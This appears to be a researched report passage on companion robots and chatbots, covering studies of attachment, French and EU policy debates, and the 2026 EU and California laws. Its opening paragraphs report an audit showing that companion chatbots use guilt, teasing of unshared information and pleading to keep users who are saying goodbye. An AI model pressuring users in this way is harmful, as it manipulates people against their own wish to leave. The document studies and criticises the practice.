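De Freitas and colleagues also studied only chatbots, and looked at how they reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats on six companion apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving early, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described the character grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz.

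The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and was the only one of the six that did not sell premium extras at the time. This supports Tisseron's view that the business model shapes the product, although one app is little evidence for a general claim. The audit also cannot show that the other companies intended the behaviour. Several of the apps let users choose among many characters, and a model that imitates a clinging lover will produce clinging replies even if the company never asked for them.

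To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

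People stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot held something back, and anger made them write more when it was demanding. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many did so politely, as they would to a person. Tisseron's "Nutella" image therefore misses part of the problem, since a machine can also keep people from leaving by making it unpleasant to go, as he himself had observed about Pepper's slump.

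The experiment lasted minutes and its participants had not used the chatbot before, so it shows that the tactics put pressure on users, not that users become dependent. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, most of all when the language was needy or coercive, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. De Freitas and colleagues add that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers cannot leave.

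### Trials with robots at home

The closest test of Tisseron's claim about physical robots is a trial with autistic children, *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a penguin-shaped talking desktop robot. For eight weeks, half the families kept using the robot and the other half put it out of reach. The researchers then compared how the children behaved towards people.

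| Average score (start → eight weeks) | Kept the robot | Robot put away |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in social contact | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety, as rated by guardians | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

The children who kept the robot became less anxious but lost some interest in people, while the other children became much more interested in people. One boy went to a corner to play with the robot when guests came. In another family, after the robot had gone, a child began bringing his mother picture books and trying to join other children at the playground. Guardians said that children asked for the robot at first, in one case for about a week, and then settled down. Such children would probably score low on the measure of dependence that Fang and colleagues used, yet the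 robot had apparently been filling a role that people could fill.

There are other possible explanations. Guardians, who supplied most of the ratings, knew which group they were in, though the children took the test of reading emotions themselves. In 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away and completed the study, adults also did more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors. This extra attention may account for much of the improvement. Tisseron could reply that this is his point, because the robot had been keeping the child busy in the parents' place. The researchers did not record how anyone spent their time, so they treat this as a hypothesis. Results from young autistic children also cannot establish what happens to an 82-year-old widow.

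However, a trial by Murayama and Takase found evidence that a robot can reduce loneliness among older people living alone. The 73 participants, lonely people in and around Tokyo with an average age of 82, either received a BOCCO emo robot for four weeks or waited for one. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference is less than half the seven points that the researchers had assumed would be meaningful when they planned the trial.

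Other studies have had mixed results. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies of social robots and loneliness in later life, found a substantial average reduction, but only eight of the studies had a control group. Murayama and Takase mention an earlier trial in care homes in which Pepper made no significant difference to loneliness. None of these results refutes Tisseron, since a robot can relieve loneliness and still reduce a person's patience with others, but they make it harder to justify withholding robots from lonely people as a precaution.

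The argument is strongest for people who have little human company to lose. In a later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) pooled 67 participants who had used the robot, including those who had waited for it. Loneliness fell further in those who had seen or spoken to friends and relatives least often beforehand. The analysis compared users only with one another, and Murayama and Takase present the finding as a hypothesis for future trials. But it suggests that the people Tisseron wants to protect would lose the most from a ban on robots designed as companions.

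BOCCO emo is also closer to Tisseron's humanising robot than to a "Nutella" robot, because its words came largely from operators and from relatives, who could send messages by phone. Some users said it encouraged them to talk to other people, but how often they met or called friends and family did not change significantly. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), a robot led daily mental exercises for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia, who completed nearly half the sessions. Family members often had to help start a session, and occasionally joined in. If the owner of such a robot has nobody to take part in this way, somebody has to pay for people who will, as with the operators in Tokyo, and that cost may be a greater obstacle to Tisseron's alternative than buyers' preferences.

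## How policy bodies and lawmakers took up these ideas

At least two policy documents cite Tisseron by name: the conclusions that OPECST adopted after its 2015 hearing, and a study that the European Parliament commissioned in 2016. Both draw more on his account of why people grow attached to robots than on his rules. Other bodies wrote similar rules without crediting him, in one case five years before his book. A French research ethics commission doubted that fixed rules were worth writing.

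### The response in the French parliament

Geoffrey Delcroix, the CNIL official who spoke after Tisseron at the hearing, agreed that a robot's friendly manner could lead people to trust it more than they should, and saw a real risk of emotional manipulation. But according to the record by Le Déaut and Sido, he noted that CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research, had already raised the problem of trust. Its report appeared in November 2014, before Tisseron's book. Delcroix also distrusted the term "social acceptance" because it suggests that someone must persuade the public to accept a technology once engineers have developed it. He wanted a new form of consent for robots, so that a robot would not ask its owner to accept fifty pages of conditions at the press of a button.

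Delcroix raised a concern about data that Tisseron had not. He worried less about openly sensitive records than about harmless-looking data that accumulate over time. Years of weight measurements, for example, might allow someone to predict an illness. A companion robot could record when its owner gets up and how much she moves, and its maker could then learn about her health even if she had never told the robot about it.

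Renaud Champion, who directed the European industry association euRobotics, disagreed with Tisseron. He said robotics was about solving practical problems in collaboration with people, not building systems to please them, and warned that legislating too early could destroy innovation. Later that morning, though, he suggested that an independent committee certify robots before they went on sale, so he did not oppose all regulation. His concern was the physical safety of people who work beside robots, and he suggested nothing similar to address attachment to robots.

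In the conclusions it adopted in March 2016, OPECST named Tisseron and repeated his argument about people who attribute feelings to machines, including his warning that manufacturers who exploit this habit may turn the public against robots. But it did not include reminders, limits on advertising, an accessible off switch or protection against dependence in any of its eight recommendations. The closest was a general demand to protect privacy and govern the data that robots collect. The members preferred to adapt existing law case by case because robots have so many uses, and they called for more thought about ethics. To make robots acceptable without playing on people's feelings, they suggested involving future users in the design, which Tisseron had not proposed that day.

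Dominique Gillot, one of the senators present, later wrote OPECST's report on artificial intelligence with the deputy Claude de Ganay. Earlier, when OPECST discussed the 2016 conclusions, she had said that the Islamic State group was using "empathetic robots", meaning programs, to answer young people on social networks. OPECST unanimously adopted the report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, on 14 March 2017. It proposed a charter for artificial intelligence and robotics, and warned against overly strict legal constraints on research. Such a charter could have included Tisseron's rules, but the proposal is too general to credit to him.

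### Nevejans's study for the European Parliament

Nathalie Nevejans, a lawyer at the Université d'Artois, also spoke at the 2015 hearing. She argued for a law on the ethics of robotics that parliament would revise regularly, as France does with its bioethics law. The following year the European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned her to assess a draft resolution on robots. In *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique* (Nevejans, 2016), she proposed nine principles to protect people, three of which largely overlap with Tisseron's rules.

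Her principle on personal data would let users forbid a robot to collect or process such data at any time. When a family places a robot with an elderly relative, the relative must also consent, and that consent must be more than a formality at the time of purchase. This is stricter than Tisseron's position before OPECST, where he accepted the transfer of data as inevitable.

The link to Tisseron is clearest in her principle on manipulation. She argues that a robot's emotions are entirely simulated and that people may eventually forget this. She cites page 39 of his 2015 book on the danger that they will form the same ties with a robot as with another person. She also repeats the example of the soldiers, citing a University of Washington article on attachment to military robots.

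Nevejans's principle on social ties resembles Tisseron's third rule, but for a different reason. Tisseron fears that owners will come to prefer robots to people, while Nevejans fears that robots will replace human carers because they cost less, regardless of what the people receiving care prefer. She therefore proposes that robots must support people's independence and must not replace all human presence. She would consider that a robot has isolated someone who is alone with it for "a certain time". Read literally, this would apply to anyone who lives alone with a robot, including people who were just as isolated before they had one.

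Nevejans also objected to the draft's use of Asimov's laws. The draft proposed that, until robots became conscious, the laws should apply to the people who design, make and use robots. She replied that Asimov had written the laws for robots, not people, and had deliberately made them vague to create plots. Since the laws could not protect people, she suggested a general ethical framework for robotics instead.

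### What Parliament kept

The European Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), names neither Tisseron nor Nevejans. Parliament dropped the reference to conscious robots but kept Asimov's laws, reasoning that they must be addressed to people because nobody could convert them into machine code.

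The European Parliament raised all three of Tisseron's concerns. It asked for special attention to emotional connections between people and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. It singled out robots that can send sensitive data from private places, and asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to clarify the rules on their cameras and sensors. It also stressed that human contact is fundamental to care.

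An annexed charter contains a model "licence" for designers, which comes closer to Tisseron's practical demands. Under the licence, designers should make robots identifiable as robots, build in privacy protection and obvious "kill switches", and not deceive or exploit vulnerable users. The charter does not mention advertising, how a robot behaves when someone switches it off, or programs that bring people together.

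There is little reason to credit either of them with the charter. Parliament's scientific foresight unit helped to write it, and a version was already attached to the draft of May 2016, five months before Nevejans finished her study. The charter's code for engineers treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is almost exactly how a group of British researchers had put it in 2010.

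The code was voluntary, and Parliament could only request legislation through its resolution. In 2021 the Commission proposed a general law on artificial intelligence instead of the robotics directive that Parliament wanted.

### Similar rules in Britain and at the CNRS

The British text came from a workshop that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, held with its counterpart for the arts and humanities in September 2010. The participants wrote five principles for people who design, build and use robots. They rejected Asimov's laws because they thought rules should bind these people, as Tisseron's rules do.

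According to the fourth principle, robots are manufactured artefacts whose "machine nature should be transparent", and designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users. The participants accepted that a robot pet might give pleasure and some companionship, but they wanted its owner always to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and see the machinery behind the illusion.

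The British group's rule is a milder version of Tisseron's first rule and came five years earlier. The group only wanted people to be able to find out that a robot is a machine, whereas Tisseron wants them to be unable to forget it. Under the British rule, an owner who enjoys the illusion could choose not to check, which would meet Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo's objection that reminders can hurt lonely people. But the rule would not help someone who no longer wanted to check, and Tisseron worries most about such people.

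In France, COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, examined attachment to social robots on its own initiative. In *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), it uses "social robot" for chatbots and voice assistants as well as physical machines. Its concerns include emotional dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people, much as Tisseron's do. For design rules, however, it endorses earlier advice from CERNA and from the CNPEN, France's pilot committee on digital ethics. It takes the term "emotional robots" from Laurence Devillers, Tisseron's opponent in the 2020 debate. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in the COMETS working group, had spoken at the same OPECST hearing as Tisseron. He could have brought Tisseron's ideas to COMETS, but their both speaking at the hearing doesn't show that he did.

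COMETS endorses some advice that is more precise than Tisseron's. A company that programs a robot to change its user's behaviour, for example to make them drink less or exercise more, should obtain the user's consent and let them withdraw it at any time. Designers should also limit how closely a robot resembles a person. COMETS describes SimSensei Kiosk, a virtual interviewer that shows sorrow when the user seems sad, but also tells them that it is a machine and not a psychologist. The program meets the duty to disclose, but Tisseron's objection to such shows of emotion still applies.

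COMETS addresses its own five recommendations to public researchers, not manufacturers. It asks them to question the purpose of giving machines a human form or simulated emotions, because some of their work encourages attachment without enough thought about the effects. It also recommends ethics training and independent research that combines computing with psychology, law and the social sciences.

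It also calls for large, long-term studies in realistic settings of how people relate to their robots and how robots change relations between people. An observatory would collect data on users' emotional states and decisions over many years. These studies could test Tisseron's claim about dependence far better than the trials of Qrobot and BOCCO emo, which lasted only weeks. But researchers would have to collect the same kind of intimate information that Tisseron does not want manufacturers to accumulate.

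### The argument against fixed rules

CERNA shared many of these concerns but held in 2014 that new norms would soon be obsolete. It instead gave recommendations to researchers and encouraged engineering schools and universities to teach short courses on ethics. OPECST agreed with this approach because ethical questions are easiest to deal with while people are still designing a robot.

Tisseron's own proposals provide some support for CERNA, because a law based on his testimony would have regulated the wrong machines. His demands about the switch behind the neck, the colour of the eyes and the slumping head suited Nao and Pepper. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, and the chatbots that now attract the attachment he predicted have no bodies.

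But his more general demands still apply. Makers can tell users that a chatbot is a machine and what data it collects, just as they can with a robot. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed writing the law for developments foreseeable within ten or fifteen years and revising it when it became obsolete. Nevejans welcomed this idea. Revision takes time, though, and until it happened companies would face rules that no longer fitted their products.

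The record since 2014 is another reason not to rely on researchers' awareness. Ten years after CERNA's report, COMETS still found too little reflection and again asked for training. Even well-trained researchers cannot decide how a company advertises its robot or what it does with the data. CERNA's approach suits research, where people are still finding out what robots can do, but it is not enough once companies start selling robots to the public.

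### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is now the main law on the first rule. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed several deadlines but left most of Article 50, on transparency, in place. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the article's duties apply whatever a system's risk level.

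#### Making clear that it is a machine

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide an AI system meant to interact with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI by their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company selling a small plastic robot could argue that it is obvious and that no disclosure is needed. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so this argument would be weaker for a robot designed for people with dementia.

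The Act does not require Tisseron's constant reminder or a mechanical appearance, and it does not specifically ban advertising a robot as having feelings. European consumer law prohibits misleading advertising, but an authority would have to show that a slogan about a robot's heart was likely to mislead the average consumer and affect the decision to buy.

California has two narrower laws. Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, prohibits people from using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable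 person might otherwise think it was human.

When operators know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours during continuous use, along with a suggestion to take a break. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to what Tisseron asked of the French parliament, though he was thinking of the elderly. The law's definition could cover a talking robot that remembers its owner, but it excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

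#### Openness about data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that decide how to use personal data to tell people what they collect, why, how long they keep it and who receives it. Companies also need a legal basis and may collect only what their purpose requires, so the regulation demands more than openness. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required sellers of connected products to inform buyers before the sale, and therefore before they become attached to the robot. Sellers must tell them what types of data the product can generate, whether it does so continuously, and whether it can store the data on the device or on a remote server.

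The AI Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems, which infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, to inform the people exposed to them. This duty applies to a care home that uses a robot with such a system, but not to a daughter who puts the same robot in her mother's flat, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The Act prohibits using AI to infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

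None of these laws requires a connection light or a separate switch for the network. The Act may later require a stop control for some robots, because it generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must let the people supervising them interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Lawmakers have postponed most of these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI embedded in certain regulated products, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026).

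California's general privacy law gives consumers the right to know what larger businesses collect about them and to have it deleted. The companion chatbot law adds no specific limits on what operators may do with what users confide in their chatbots.

#### Preventing dependence

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans distorting someone's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to companies that sell AI systems and to those that use them, and the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Formal enforcement began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

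Both bans also apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested delayed people only briefly, and a regulator could hardly call that delay alone significant harm. The bans could apply to a robot that pressured a confused owner into buying things she could not afford. They do not cover what Tisseron means by dependence, where an owner stops calling her friends simply because the robot is such good company.

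California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation. An early version of the bill went further on dependence by requiring operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers at slot machines. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to offer programs that put users in touch with other people.
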